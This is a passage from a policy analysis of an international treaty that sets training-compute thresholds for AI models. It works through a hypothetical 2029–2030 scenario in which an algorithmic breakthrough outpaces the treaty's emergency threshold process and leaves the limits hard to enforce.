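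The threshold then halves to 2 × 10^23 in January 2030 and reaches the floor of 10^23 in July, only two and a half years after the treaty began. Governments would have known since early 2029 that this was likely. But amendments to the Montreal Protocol have taken more than two years to enter into force, so an amendment to lower the floor might well take effect too late.

### A tenfold breakthrough in a month

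Now suppose that a company works on a new training method in October 2029, and by 1 November the method needs only a tenth of the computation. The capability that took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP now takes about 3.7 × 10^22. This is just below the reporting threshold of 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so another developer using the same method could reach the capability without having to report the run.

The company itself would probably use the method on a larger run. It notifies its regulator of a run of 10^24 FLOP and finishes it on 1 February 2030. Two institutes find that the model performs as if it had been trained with ten times as much computation. The panel spends a month checking that the company has not understated the computation it used. On 1 March the panel uses the emergency power to cut the threshold from 2 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is almost exactly what the capability now requires.

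So the threshold is right on the day it changes, but by then four months have passed since the method first worked. If the method had leaked in November, a group with 100 H100 chips could have used it to reach the capability in less than five days. Any models trained this way would be exempt, because their training began before the emergency. Officials could designate them individually only if they knew the models existed. Every developer would also learn from the emergency order that a method needing far less compute was available to anyone who could find or steal it.

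The legal failure comes when the emergency number expires on 28 August 2030. The parties cannot confirm it because it is below the floor that persuaded cautious parliaments to join. Unless enough states have ratified an amendment by then, the threshold returns to 10^23 FLOP, about twelve times too high.

Negotiators could let the parties renew an emergency threshold by a two-thirds vote every 180 days while states considered an amendment. That would close the legal gap, but parliaments could no longer be sure that their countries would stay above the floor for more than short periods, and some would refuse to ratify on those terms.

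Enforcement would still fail at a threshold of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, because 100 chips could exceed it in a little over two days, and thousands of companies and university departments might own that many. A threshold this low would mostly burden developers who reported their training honestly, because those who wanted to hide theirs could easily ignore it.
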